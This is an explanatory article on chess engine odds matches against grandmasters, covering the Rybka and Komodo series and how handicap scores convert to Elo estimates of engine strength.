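# Chess engine odds matches against grandmasters as a measure of how far engines exceed human play

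## What is an odds match, and why use one to measure how far engines are ahead?

An odds match is a series of chess games in which the stronger side starts with a disadvantage, called odds or a handicap, so that the weaker side has a real chance. The stronger side may play without a pawn or piece, give the opponent free opening moves, take less time on the clock, or have its draws counted as losses. Masters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries regularly gave odds, partly because they played for money and had to persuade amateurs to bet against them. Handicaps had almost vanished from serious chess when the makers of chess engines (programs that play chess, such as Rybka, Komodo and Leela Chess Zero) revived them. Since 2007, engines have played a series of odds matches against grandmasters, who hold the highest title awarded by FIDE, the international chess federation.

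By 2015, the best human players had no realistic chance on even terms against a modern engine running on a smartphone, according to *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis on an engine that taught itself chess. Engines are therefore stronger, but even games are a poor way to measure by how much.

### Why even games measure so little

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating, a number named after the physicist Arpad Elo, whose system FIDE adopted in 1970. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points each player will score, with a win counting one point and a draw half. If d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, that player's expected score is

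expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Turned round, the formula converts a score into a lead, with s for the share of points scored:

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%. Near 100%, the curve flattens, so very different leads predict almost the same score. The table applies the second formula to a 100-game match, then adds half a point, as if one loss had been a draw.

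| Engine's score in 100 games | Implied lead (Elo points) | Implied lead with half a point more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 3 |
| 75 | 191 | 196 |
| 90 | 382 | 392 |
| 99 | 798 | 920 |
| 99.5 | 920 | no upper limit |

One half-point changes the estimate by 3 rating points in the top row and by more than 120 near the bottom. Scores around 99% vary less from match to match than scores around 50%, but even after allowing for that, the error in d is about five times as large at 99% as at 50%.

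The choice of curve also starts to matter at scores near 100%. In the conversion table in Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), a score of 50% corresponds to a lead of 0 to 3 points and a score of 99% to a lead of 620 to 735. Elo based his table on the normal curve, while the formula above uses the logistic curve, which agrees closely with his in the middle but gives 798 points at 99%.

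*The New Chess World Champion*, an essay on Komodo's victory in an engine championship, explains the same difficulty in terms of draws. If a person rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine and loses the rest, the engine's rating cannot exceed 3600. An engine rated 4000 would draw one game in 500 against the same player. A top grandmaster would have to play hundreds of games, and lose nearly all of them, before the results could distinguish the two engines.

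A second difficulty is that ratings are meaningful only within a group of players who play one another. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. FIDE ratings come from games between people, while engines are rated on separate lists from games against each other. Lai put the best engines of 2015 above 3200 and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, at 2853, but added that computers had played too few games against FIDE-rated opponents to establish how the two scales relate. It is therefore unclear what the difference between the two figures means.

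Engine rating lists can measure very large gaps between engines. In *PAWN*, a paper on the value of chess pieces, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) give the first version of Stockfish a rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692, and expect the older program to win none of 100 games. (The rating formula gives it an expected total of 0.4 points.) A direct match would therefore be a poor way to measure the 945-point gap, but many engines fall in between, and each scores enough points against those near its own strength to link the ratings. There are no human players between Carlsen and the best engines to link their ratings in the same way.

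An odds match addresses both difficulties. The handicap brings the score closer to 50%, where it determines the rating difference d fairly well, and the opponent has a FIDE rating, so the result is on the human scale. However, the method introduces a new unknown, the value of the handicap.

### The ladder of handicaps

Most estimates of that worth come from Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has played thousands of handicap games by his own count. He worked on the engine Rybka with its originator, Vasik Rajlich, and his tuning of its evaluation function contributed to a big jump in strength in 2008, according to *The New Chess World Champion*. He then wrote Komodo with Don Dailey. The usual conversion figures therefore come from someone who helped build two of the engines they are used to measure.

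The table below lists the classical handicaps roughly in order of size. An evaluation is an engine's score for a position, measured in pawns. Kaufman published the evaluations used here in 2024. The Elo values come from *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015), a report by the organiser of Komodo's matches in Prague. Squares are named by file (a to h) and rank (1 to 8), so the pawn in front of the bishop beside the king starts on f2 for White and f7 for Black.

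| Handicap | What the engine gives | Kaufman's evaluation (pawns) | Elo value in Gersenson's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn (f2) | plays White without the f2 pawn | 0.71 | none listed |
| Pawn and move | plays Black without the f7 pawn | 1.20 | 450 |
| Exchange | starts without a rook, the human without a knight | none listed | 500 |
| Two pawns | starts without two pawns (c7 and f7 for the evaluation) | 2.03 | 400–700, pair not named |
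| Knight | starts without a knight | 2.81 | 1,100 |
| Rook | starts without the a1 rook | 3.70 | 1,400 |
| Queen | starts without the queen | 7.95 | 2,000 |

Before ratings existed, chess players used this ladder of odds to describe how strong someone was. A nineteenth-century amateur was called a "rook player" or a "pawn and move player" according to the odds he needed against a master, much as a golfer has a handicap today.

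The evaluations differ from the values beginners learn, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A clean extra pawn in the opening scores below 1.00 because the defender keeps decent drawing chances, as Kaufman explained in *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You* (2024). In an endgame, the same extra pawn can score far above 1.00. The rook is worth only 0.89 more than the knight because it starts in a corner behind its own pawns and needs open lines to be useful, whereas a knight can jump over the pawns on the first move.

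In *Human odds games*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, koedem (2019) asked for a scale of fair handicaps and described some games he had played against Komodo at rook odds. Komodo usually outplayed him until he thought of giving up a rook for a minor piece (a bishop or knight), which left him a minor piece ahead and made the games much easier. He wondered whether knight odds might be just as good for the player receiving them. Kaufman replied that rook odds are the larger handicap at every level, by roughly 7 to 5, because most games open up as pieces are exchanged and the rook then dominates the knight.

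Removing Black's f7 pawn is a handicap worth more than a pawn because it exposes the king and opens the diagonal from h5 to e8. After White's natural first move, the king's pawn to e4, the white queen threatens to give check on h5. Most of Black's usual replies then fail. Advancing the king's pawn to e5 loses at once, and advancing a pawn to c5 or d5 gives up a second pawn for some compensation.

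The other reason is that the engine, playing Black, gives up the first move, which Kaufman values at 0.17. The engine moves first at f2 odds and the human moves first at f7 odds, so this change accounts for about 0.34 of the 0.49 difference between the two handicaps, if evaluations simply add up. The exposed king would account for the remaining 0.15. Removing a different pawn is usually a smaller handicap because it opens a line for the odds-giver's rook, bishop or queen.

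### From a score to a rating

The conversion has three terms:

engine strength = opponent's rating + handicap value + Elo difference implied by the score

The last term is negative if the engine scores less than half. Suppose a grandmaster with a FIDE rating of 2600 plays eight games against an engine at pawn and move, and the engine scores 5 points, or 62.5%. The formula converts that score to a lead of 89 points. With pawn and move counted as 450 points, the engine's strength is 2600 + 450 + 89 = 3139. If the best human player is rated 2850, the engine's superhuman margin, its lead over the best people at ordinary chess, is about 290 points. The calculation doesn't use the engine's rating on the computer lists. Rybka's 2008 match with the grandmaster Vadim Milov led to an estimate of this kind.

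With only eight games, half a point either way would move the invented result by 45 to 50 points. Elo gives a standard deviation of 94 points for a performance over nine games and 52 over thirty. Playing more games reduces this error, but any error in the 450 carries over in full to the answer, however long the match is.

In the 1986 second edition of his book, Elo asked what rating difference would justify a given material handicap and concluded that theory provides no answer. A reliable answer would require controlled matches of at least thirty games each. Equal players would meet on level terms and then with each giving odds in turn, while unequal players would meet with and without odds. Games between engines have since supplied some of this evidence, but people may not respond to a missing pawn as engines do.

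Kaufman (2008), in *The Frank Berry U.S. Championship is Coming Up (May 13-21)*, a tournament notice that reprints his 1999 article on the value of the pieces, used a different method to estimate what material is worth in rating points. He searched nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300 for positions with unequal material, and compared the players' results with their ratings. He put a pawn at about 200 points, but the games themselves showed only about 100. He doubled that on the "fair but arbitrary" assumption that a player who is behind in material has, on average, compensation for half of it. As a check, he noted that the first move is worth about 40 points in master play. Moving first puts White half a move ahead, so a full move is worth about 80 points. In opening theory a pawn is worth two to three moves, and two and a half moves come to 200 points. Counting a knight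 as 3½ pawns, he valued it at 700 points, so a fair opponent for Garry Kasparov at knight odds would be rated 2115, against Kasparov's rating of 2815 at the time.

### Why a handicap has no fixed Elo value

In 2008 Kaufman estimated that the same knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the player receiving it is near the level of an international master (about 2400), the title below grandmaster. Kaufman was rated about 2400 himself, and from many games with students he estimated that he would break even giving a knight to an 1800 player, which makes it worth about 600 points. He thought the gap was smaller among weaker players, with an 1800 player able to give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. Among average eight-year-olds, he called the knight a slight edge, worth perhaps 50 points.

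Starting a knight ahead matters less between weak players because they lose pieces anyway. A child with an extra knight may well leave a knight or a queen to be taken within ten moves, and so may the opponent, so the initial advantage has little to do with who wins. A master seldom gives material back for nothing, and can exchange pieces, keep the position quiet and head for an endgame where the extra knight decides the game. The same handicap therefore has a larger effect on results, and so a higher Elo value, when the players are stronger.

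Kaufman offered a rule for this growth in his replies to koedem. For games at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, between players whose ratings average 2000, he valued the f2 pawn at 100 points, pawn and move at 200, a knight at 500 and a rook at 700. For other averages, he multiplied these values by (average/2000)². At an average of 3000 the factor is 2.25, so pawn and move is worth 450 points, which matches Gersenson's table.

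The rule also matches his older estimates fairly well. Under it, a knight is worth about 760 points in the Kasparov case, where he had said 700. It is worth 550 between a 2400 and an 1800 player, where he had said 600, and about 1,050 near master level, where he had said 1,000. He called the scale his best guess, and all these figures draw on one person's experience, so their agreement mainly shows that his judgement has been consistent. However, he also said that the rule fits data from engine games and from engines' games with top grandmasters.

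The rule uses the average of the two players' ratings, but in an odds match the engine's rating is unknown. The solution is to guess it, calculate the handicap value, correct the guess and repeat until the numbers settle. In the invented match above, this makes pawn and move worth about 405 points instead of 450 and lowers the engine's estimated rating from 3139 to about 3094. The choice of value matters more at knight odds, where plausible values run from 700 to 1,100 points even among strong players, a spread wider than the whole margin in the example.

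The values also depend on the time limit. Kaufman estimates that a three-minute game calls for about twice the handicap of a slow game between the same two players.

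## What did Rybka's odds matches of 2007 and 2008 show?

When Kaufman joined the Rybka team at the start of 2007, he wanted the engine to become strong enough to give a grandmaster pawn and move in a serious match. *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) describes how the team worked up to that handicap through smaller ones. The table lists the main matches against grandmasters, with Rybka's score first. A time limit of 45+10 means 45 minutes for the whole game plus 10 seconds per move.

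| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Jaan Ehlvest | a different pawn each game, Rybka White | 45+10 | 5.5–2.5 |
| July 2007 | Jaan Ehlvest | Rybka Black, with a three-move opening book | twice as much time for Ehlvest | 4.5–1.5 |
| August 2007 | Joel Benjamin | a different pawn each game, alternating colours | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2008 | Joel Benjamin | Rybka Black, draws count as losses | 90+30 | 6–2 |
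| March 2008 | Roman Dzindzichashvili | a different pawn each game, Rybka Black | 45+10 | 4–4 |
| 28 July 2008 | Roman Dzindzichashvili | pawn and move | 30+20 | 2.5–1.5 |
| September 2008 | Vadim Milov | three different handicaps | 90+30 | 3.5–4.5 |

### Ehlvest and Benjamin

Ehlvest had once ranked fifth in the world. Soltis (2007), in *COMPUTER AT ODDS WITH BOOKED-UP FOE*, reported that Ehlvest's supporters excused the March result by saying that the missing pawns had forced him, rather than the engine, into unfamiliar positions. In the July rematch, Rybka kept all its pawns, but Ehlvest had White in every game and twice the thinking time, and Rybka's opening book (its stored library of opening moves) stopped after the third move. Ehlvest lost again by a similar margin.

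Benjamin, a three-time US champion, had beaten IBM's computer Deep Blue 2–0 in 1995 and then worked on it as a chess consultant. In *Details about the Rybka v Joel Benjamin match*, Banks relayed Kaufman's terms. Rybka played Black in the four games where it gave up a rook's or bishop's pawn, and White in the other four. Benjamin received $200 for each point he scored.

The official score of 4.5–3.5 makes this match look closer than it was. The Rybka team forfeited one game because it had set an invalid option in the engine, and Kaufman counts the match as 5–3 with the replay included. Polgar's *Rybka 4 Benjamin 3* lists the first seven games, of which Benjamin won only game 1. The final score implies that game 8 was a draw, so game 1 must be the forfeit, and he won no other game. In game 6, at pawn and move, Benjamin repeated moves for a draw from what looked like the better position. A reader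 replying to Banks (2007), in *Rybka v Joel Benjamin (Game 6)*, thought Benjamin was running short of time.

The draw-odds match of January 2008 is useful because Rybka's rating can be estimated from it with almost no adjustment for the handicap. All the pieces were on the board, and Rybka won six games and drew two. By ordinary scoring that is 7–1, which corresponds to a lead of 338 rating points. Kaufman, replying to Banks (2022), in *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match*, added this lead and 35 points for the white pieces to Benjamin's rating of about 2600, which gave Rybka 2973. If Rybka had scored half a point less, the estimate would have been about 2890, and with half a point more it would have been about 3105. Draw odds also affect how people play, since Benjamin could aim for a draw in every game.

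### Dzindzichashvili's three encounters

Dzindzichashvili had once been among the world's top ten. By 2008 his FIDE rating was 2548, though Kaufman still considered him extremely strong at fast chess. He played Rybka three times that year.

The eight games they played in March at 45+10 ended 4–4. Polgar lists two wins for each side and four draws. One reply to Mike S. (2008), in *GM Dzindzichashvili*, called this a very good result for the human at that time limit, arguing that an extra pawn matters little to someone who will lose material in time trouble anyway.

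The two sides then agreed on a four-game tiebreak. Kaufman had meanwhile replaced his four-core computer with an eight-core one, so he raised the handicap to pawn and move. They played at 25+10, but Dzindzichashvili was very ill that day and lost three games, offering little resistance. Kaufman set the result aside as unfair, although counting those games would have raised the estimate of the strength of his own engine, Rybka.

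The new match took place at Kaufman's home in Maryland on 28 July, with four games at 30+20. Dzindzichashvili had recovered and had just won the South Carolina Open. He received a small fee plus $50 for each point. Rybka 3 ran on the eight-core computer with its contempt set to 60. Contempt makes an engine avoid draws, on the assumption that its opponent is weaker. At 60, Rybka would head for a draw only if it evaluated its position as more than 0.6 of a pawn behind. It started the game much further behind than that, so Dzindzichashvili could still draw from a good position, but not easily after losing most of his advantage.

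He opened every game with the queen's pawn. Rybka evaluated White's advantage at 0.91 pawns after that move and 1.17 after the king's pawn, so he gave up about a quarter of a pawn, but he avoided most of Kaufman's small opening book and the open positions in which engines are strongest.

Game 1 was a draw. White's advantage fell from 1.12 pawns to about half a pawn by move 16, and Dzindzichashvili then chose an endgame and allowed a repetition of moves. In game 2 his advantage reached 1.36 pawns, and he returned the extra pawn for space and an attack on the king. In *Handicap match*, Silver (2008) thought a bishop move to g5 on move 25 or 26 would have been very strong, although Silver's own engine analysis put the advantage after it at only about 0.4 pawns. Short of time, Dzindzichashvili got into a worse position, blundered and resigned.

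Dzindzichashvili, playing White, should have won game 3. Kaufman had picked the Semi-Slav Defence for Rybka, which he later called a very poor decision, and White's advantage grew to two pawns. Advancing the h-pawn on move 52 would have won, but Dzindzichashvili waited one move, and Rybka gave up a rook for a knight to block the position. Dzindzichashvili could not see a way through and had little time left, so he offered a draw. Kaufman then let Rybka play out the final position at three seconds a move, and White won. Even a computer did not find the pawn move easily. In analysis posted the next day in *Handicap match* (Blass, 2008), an older version of Rybka rated a king move higher for most of the first 11 minutes.

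In game 4 White's evaluation again reached 1.36. He lost much of that advantage with an inaccurate 16th move but still reached the endgame a pawn ahead. He lost the pawn through a mistake on move 36, and the game ended in a draw.

Dzindzichashvili had an advantage of at least 1.36 in three of the four games but won none of them. Kaufman acknowledged that the result might have been different at a standard tournament time limit.

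### How much four games can establish

Rybka's score of 62.5% corresponds to a lead of 89 rating points at pawn and move. Elo's standard deviation of 94 points for nine games rises to about 141 for four, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. Two standard deviations either way give a rough 95% range of −193 to +371, so Dzindzichashvili could have been clearly the stronger side at these odds. If he had pushed the h-pawn in time and won game 3, the score would have been 2–2 and the estimated lead zero.

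Later in 2008, Kaufman valued pawn and move at 500 points, which puts Rybka's strength at 2548 + 500 + 89 = 3137. His more recent rule, which he gave for faster games, makes the handicap worth about 390 points here and the total about 3025. The two estimates differ by roughly 110 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty range of more than 560 points that results from such a short match.

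### Knight odds were too much

Rybka could not overcome as large a handicap as its ratings suggested. Before the July match, an intermediate version played without one of its knights against John Meyer, a FIDE Master (the title below International Master) rated 2284, and lost 0–4 (Kaufman 2008, *Rybka vs Meyer*).

One forum poster had calculated that the knight-odds match between Rybka and Meyer should be about level. The poster took Rybka's rating of 3129 from a list of engine ratings and subtracted 900 for the knight, counting it as three pawns worth 300 points each, which left 2229. Meyer won all four games, which would happen at most once in 16 such matches between equal players, so some part of the calculation was probably wrong. Other posters blamed the 3129, which was not a FIDE rating. In *Rybka (without Nb1) vs FM Meyer (ELO 2280) 0-3 (PGN)!*, Ansari (2008), who had also beaten Rybka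 at knight odds, pointed to its style of play. When far behind, it repeated moves and played only to equalise, which made it predictable.

Rybka did much better with smaller handicaps. Meyer lost a rematch 1–3 at pawn and three moves, where the human makes three moves within his own half of the board before the engine replies. His brother Eugene, an international master rated 2443, lost 0.5–3.5 at pawn and two moves. Kaufman concluded that players of John Meyer's level needed a handicap larger than pawn and three moves but smaller than a knight.

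### Milov and the blocked positions

Milov, rated 2705 and ranked 28th in the world, was Rybka's first opponent above 2700. He played at 90+30, a standard time limit for serious tournaments. Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, gives the results by handicap and estimates each handicap's value. The last column of the table applies the conversion formula to each group of games separately.

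| Handicap | Rybka's score | Handicap value | Implied rating of Rybka |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, Milov White | 1.5 out of 2 | 50 | 2946 |
| Pawn and move | 0.5 out of 2 | 500 | 3014 |
| Exchange | 1.5 out of 4 | 450 | 3066 |

Kaufman had expected almost exactly this pattern. He thought Rybka would win the even games and lose at pawn and move, and that the exchange-odds games would decide the match. The exchange-odds games were harder for the engine than the material alone implied. Rybka started without the a1 rook, so it could not castle queenside. Milov could castle queenside more easily than usual because he started without his b8 knight, and he did so in two of the four games.

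Milov's win at pawn and move came from a blocked position, in which the two sides' pawns stand head to head and few pieces can get past them. An engine searches sequences of moves and evaluates the positions at the end. If nothing can change for twenty moves, most sequences end in similar evaluations, and the search gives little reason to prefer any of them. A person can use those moves to prepare a single pawn advance. In this game, he slowly built up an attack on the king's side, where he had his extra pawn, while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late for counterplay.

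Handicaps make this weakness worse. Kaufman observed that Rybka, when behind in material, often closed the position itself to make a draw more likely. After the July match, Robert Hyatt, the author of the engine Crafty, had argued with Blass about the same habit. Hyatt said that a strong person giving odds never locks the pawns, because this throws away the advantage in tactical skill that justified the odds. Blass answered that every move loses against perfect play when the f7 pawn is missing, so opening the position might only have lost faster. But he agreed that engines did not consider what an opponent was likely to miss.

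Hyatt's argument is the stronger one for results against people. An engine that assumes perfect replies will do worse in a handicap game than its strength allows, so these matches probably understate how well Rybka would have done in even games. Even games wouldn't have recovered all the points it lost in blocked positions, though, because the same defence could work there. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes a 2008 game in which Nakamura let Rybka close the board and then gave up both his rooks. Rybka eventually advanced a pawn to avoid a draw under the rule that limits play to 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. This was a serious error, and Nakamura won in 271 moves.

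After Milov's win, Kaufman thought he should have set Rybka's contempt higher than 50, which might have prevented some of the blocking moves. He also thought that pawn and move was too generous against an elite grandmaster at a slow time limit, and that giving up the f2 or c7 pawn would have been more suitable.

### Kaufman's rating for Rybka

Kaufman used the match to estimate what FIDE rating Rybka 3 would earn on his eight-core computer if it regularly played the world's top five. He first averaged the handicap values over the eight games:

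(2 × 50 + 2 × 500 + 4 × 450) / 8 = 362.5, or about 363

Adding this to Milov's rating gives 2705 + 363 = 3068, the rating at which Rybka would have been expected to score 50%. It scored 3.5 out of 8, or 43.75%, which corresponds to a deficit of 44 points and a rating of 3068 − 44 = 3024. Kaufman gives this as about 3025. His calculations for three other matches with Rybka 3 or a similar version gave somewhat higher ratings, and he settled on a range of 3000 to 3100.

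That range is narrower than the evidence supports. A rating estimate from eight games has a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the Milov match alone is consistent with anything from roughly 2825 to 3225. The other matches help, but they rely on handicap values from the same source. Kaufman had derived these values from mostly fast games between engines and extrapolated them to slower play. If pawn and move and the exchange were each worth 100 points less, the estimate from the Milov match would fall by 75. The two even games largely avoid this problem, but two games alone are very weak evidence.

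Engine rating lists put Rybka at around 3200. Kaufman cited some evidence that games between engines overstate the differences between them by about 25%, which would reduce 3200 to about 3100. He didn't show the arithmetic, but it works if the listed and corrected ratings agree at 2700, since a listed lead of 500 points then shrinks to 500 / 1.25 = 400. A plausible reason for the overstatement is that engines play alike. An engine that searches slightly deeper than another calculates nearly everything its opponent does and a little more, and this small advantage decides many games. The extra depth may matter less against a person, who chooses moves differently and can block the position.

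The correction makes a large difference to Rybka's estimated lead over the best humans. A rating of 3000 to 3100 puts it about 150 to 250 points above Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851, while 3200 would put it about 350 above. Milov believed he could compete in a single match with no handicap beyond the white pieces if he had a copy of the program, similar hardware and about a month of paid preparation. Kaufman doubted that anyone could score more than about 30% under those conditions. Allowing 50 points for White, a 30% score implies a lead of about 200 points, in the middle of the 150-to-250 range.

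These figures also depend on the computer and the clock. Not long before the Milov match, grandmaster Eugene Perelshteyn, rated 2555, played two games against Rybka with White and ten times as much time. Rybka also could not calculate during his turns. The announcement Banks posted in *Rybka v GM Perelshteyn 1.5-0.5* compared this to running the engine on an ordinary single-processor machine, and Rybka still won. The human's time may matter more than the engine's hardware. In his 2022 reply to Banks, Kaufman suggested that an older Rybka, running on one core of a modern processor, might perform at 2825 against grandmasters in slow games and at 2961 with 15+10. The clock alone would then account for 136 points, nearly as much as the lower end of the 2008 margin.

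## What did Komodo's odds matches of 2015 and 2016 show?

Six years after Milov beat Rybka, engines were again giving odds to leading grandmasters. The table lists the main matches, with the engine's score first. Komodo played at 45+15 in all except the last.

| Date | Engine | Opponent | Handicap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Stockfish | Hikaru Nakamura | h7 pawn, then b7 pawn | 1.5–0.5 |
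| August 2015 | Komodo | Petr Neuman | two pawns (c2 and f2) | 1–4 |
| August 2015 | Komodo | Petr Neuman | pawn and move | 1–0 |
| September 2015 | Komodo | Sergei Movsesian | pawn and move | 3–1 |
| September 2015 | Komodo | Sergei Movsesian | exchange | 1.5–0.5 |
| January 2016 | Komodo | Victor Mikhalevski | pawn and two moves, exchange, two pawns | 5–1 |
| January 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura | a different one each game | 2.5–1.5 |
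| June 2016 | Komodo | Sergey Erenburg | time only | 3.5–0.5 |

Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish in a single day in California. In the first two he could consult an old version of Rybka on a 2008 laptop, and Stockfish won that half 1.5–0.5. In the other two he had no computer, but he had White and an extra pawn. The organisers rolled a die to choose which pawn Stockfish would play without, as Klein reported in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*. Nakamura lost his advantage in the h-pawn game and drew by perpetual check. He needed to win the b-pawn game to tie the match, but lost it after 97 moves, at the end of a day with more than ten hours of chess. Kaufman considered both handicaps much smaller than the f7 pawn.

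### Neuman and Movsesian

Komodo's first grandmaster opponent in Prague, Neuman, was rated only 2464, but Komodo gave him two pawns. He drew the first two games, then won the next three in the endgame by setting up a solid pawn structure and exchanging pieces, as Gersenson describes. Each exchange left Komodo with fewer pieces to make threats with, while Neuman kept his two extra pawns.

Komodo's team conceded the sixth two-pawn game and offered Neuman a game at pawn and move instead. He resigned after 34 moves. Komodo's win is weak evidence because, as chessico objected in *Two Pawn Handicap*, the game was unscheduled and Neuman had no chance to prepare for it. He had also never played at those odds before.

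The choice of pawns made the handicap especially large. Kaufman decided in the same thread that he should have removed the a-pawn and one other. In *Return Match for Komodo*, he quotes a later comparison of two pairs of pawns by Kai Laskos, a frequent poster on TalkChess. Komodo evaluated the loss of the c2 and f2 pawns at 1.61 pawns and the loss of the e2 and f2 pawns at 1.64, but in blitz games against itself, removing the first pair lowered its strength by 700 rating points and removing the second by 610. When Neuman returned in August 2016, Komodo played without its e-pawn and one other but kept its f-pawn. Neuman drew the first game and lost the second.

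Movsesian was a much stronger opponent. He had been ranked tenth in the world in 2009, and in September 2015 his FIDE rating was 2658 in standard chess and 2723 in rapid. Kaufman announced the match in *Komodo vs. Movsesian* (2015) and changed the exchange handicap so that Black's remaining queenside rook started on b8. This prevented Movsesian from castling queenside, which Milov had done twice against Rybka. Kaufman expected Komodo to score 2.5 out of 6. Gersenson, who made Komodo's moves on the board, said he would be surprised if Movsesian lost any of the pawn-and-move games.

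Komodo won 4.5–1.5, including two wins and two draws at pawn and move. On the first day, cleaners pulled out the internet cable to the 24-core server, and Gersenson said in the same thread that he had used his dual-core notebook to hold the draw in game 2. The delay pushed game 3 to the second day, when Movsesian had to play four games and lost three.

Komodo also won a match against the American grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman that autumn. In their pawn-and-move game, it moved its king up the board to force checkmate, according to *Komodo Rocks Lenderman Nakamura Match Slated For Jan* (2015). In early January 2016 it beat Mikhalevski, rated 2528, by 5–1. In the last game, Mikhalevski gave back one of his two extra pawns to reach a favourable knight endgame that he might have won, but Komodo drew.

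By then Komodo had played 32 games against grandmasters at handicaps of the exchange, pawn and move, pawn and two moves, or two pawns other than f2, and had lost none of them. Kaufman, quoted in *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski* (2016), said grandmasters could draw at these handicaps without much difficulty but found it extremely hard to win.

### Nakamura's four games

Nakamura, rated 2787, was by far the strongest opponent Komodo had faced at odds. According to Kaufman's *Nakamura vs. Komodo* (2016), he was also first in the world at blitz and had played many blitz games against computers. He received a fee plus $200 for a draw or $600 for a win, so he had a reason to play for wins.

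In game 1, Komodo gave Nakamura odds of pawn and move, which it evaluated as a 1.5-pawn advantage for him. Nakamura exchanged queens by move 6. In notes reprinted in ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016), Kaufman called this line a poor choice for a player hoping to win, because it gave up the initiative. Nakamura's one clear mistake was moving a bishop to b5 on move 11. Komodo then sacrificed two more pawns for an attack, and Nakamura later sacrificed a piece for pawns to reach an endgame he could expect to draw.

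On move 41 Komodo exchanged its knight for Nakamura's last bishop. Komodo was then a bishop ahead for two pawns, but Nakamura had a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. Komodo still showed an advantage of 0.85 in its favor when the game ended in a draw. Kaufman thought Nakamura would probably have held anyway, but he agreed with critics that the exchange made the draw too easy. "Computers assume the opponent will see what they see," he wrote, which he considered a poor assumption in a handicap game. Rybka had shown the same weakness in 2008.

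In game 2, Komodo played without its f2 pawn. It started 0.65 behind and had equalised by move 29. It advanced a pawn to d7, one square from promotion, but Nakamura had a pawn on a2 by then and drew by checking the king with his rook.

In game 3, Komodo gave Nakamura the exchange, the handicap he thought gave him his best chance. He increased his advantage from 1.44 to nearly two pawns by move 12, and Kaufman was expecting Komodo to lose. On move 14 Nakamura could have reached a winning position by capturing a pawn *en passant*, but he advanced his a-pawn and Komodo regained the exchange. Nakamura was still much better. On move 20 he made a natural rook move that blocked his queen's path to the kingside, where he wanted to attack. He later sacrificed a knight and reached a position that Kaufman thought Nakamura would probably have won against any human, but Komodo found the defence and drew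 by perpetual check.

In game 4, Nakamura had White and odds of four moves: his king's pawn, queen's pawn and king's knight had already moved, and it was still his turn. Kaufman ranked this handicap between odds of the f2 pawn and odds of pawn and move. Nakamura used his extra moves to gain space, where Kaufman would have developed pieces, and little of the advantage remained by move 15. Komodo equalised, gained the advantage and won in 58 moves. In the discussion that followed Leto's (2016) *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, posted before the last two games, Laskos called this handicap the trickiest for Nakamura. Extra moves lose their value unless the player attacks accurately, whereas an extra pawn remains after quiet moves and exchanges.

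Komodo did not need large blunders from the grandmasters to get these results. Reviewing the whole series, Kaufman said that very few of their mistakes lost more than 1.5 pawns, but that several lost about one pawn and many lost more than half a pawn. Three half-pawn mistakes are enough to cancel the advantage of pawn-and-move odds.

### Estimating the value of a handicap from engine games

To turn these scores into ratings, the Komodo team needed Elo values for the handicaps, which it tried to get from games between engines. The early results depended heavily on the opponent. A knight seemed to be worth about 700 points when Komodo gave knight odds to unrelated engines. When Komodo gave the same odds to its own previous version, it scored 3 draws and no wins in 404 games, which implied a value well over 1,000 points.

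Kaufman's explanation was that two versions of the same engine agree about which positions are bad for the side giving odds, so the side ahead is less likely to avoid them by accident. Unrelated engines disagree more and get into wild positions where the extra piece matters less. He thought games between related versions were a better guide to how people play, since people also avoid wild positions when they are ahead.

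A few days before the Neuman match, Komodo played without its c2 and f2 pawns against an old version of Rybka in fast games and won 27–13. Gersenson calculated a performance rating of 3150 and thought it a bad sign for grandmasters rated 2500. Blass, in *13 years of computer chess*, answered that by this logic Komodo could give any grandmaster a knight at blitz, and guessed that old engines play badly when far ahead. Neuman then scored 4 out of 5 with the same two extra pawns, which supported Blass.

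The engine's settings also affected its results. Laskos ran 500-game matches in which a slower copy of Komodo gave two pawns to a faster copy. Making the slower copy treat a draw as 0.75 of a pawn worse than before improved its result by 77 rating points.

Before the Movsesian match, Kaufman simulated pawn and move with unequal time. If Komodo played itself with equal time, the side with the extra pawn would win nearly every game, and the score would be too lopsided to be useful. He therefore gave the side with the extra pawn 1 minute plus 1 second per move, and the side without it 30 minutes plus 30 seconds. The shorter time makes the favoured side play like a weaker opponent. The handicap is then worth the value of the time difference plus whatever lead the favoured side still has:

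handicap value = value of the time difference + remaining lead

White, with the extra pawn, won 10 games, drew 7 and lost 1, a score of 75%, or a lead of 191 rating points. Later in the Movsesian thread, Kaufman put the handicap at about 640 points, which means he counted the thirtyfold time difference as roughly 450. In three of the games, White gave back a pawn on move 3 to develop faster and scored only 1 out of 3. Kaufman argued that no person would do this against a much stronger player. Without those games, White scored 12.5 out of 15, a lead of 280 points, which raised the handicap to 730. The same method gave about 500 points for the exchange.

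Gersenson pointed out that the estimate for pawn and move had gone from 450 to 650 in two weeks. The table he published after the match still listed 450. With eighteen games, the standard deviation is about 65 points, so sampling error alone could account for roughly 130 points either way. The 450 points for the time difference are a further assumption, and an engine short of time does not make the same mistakes as a grandmaster.

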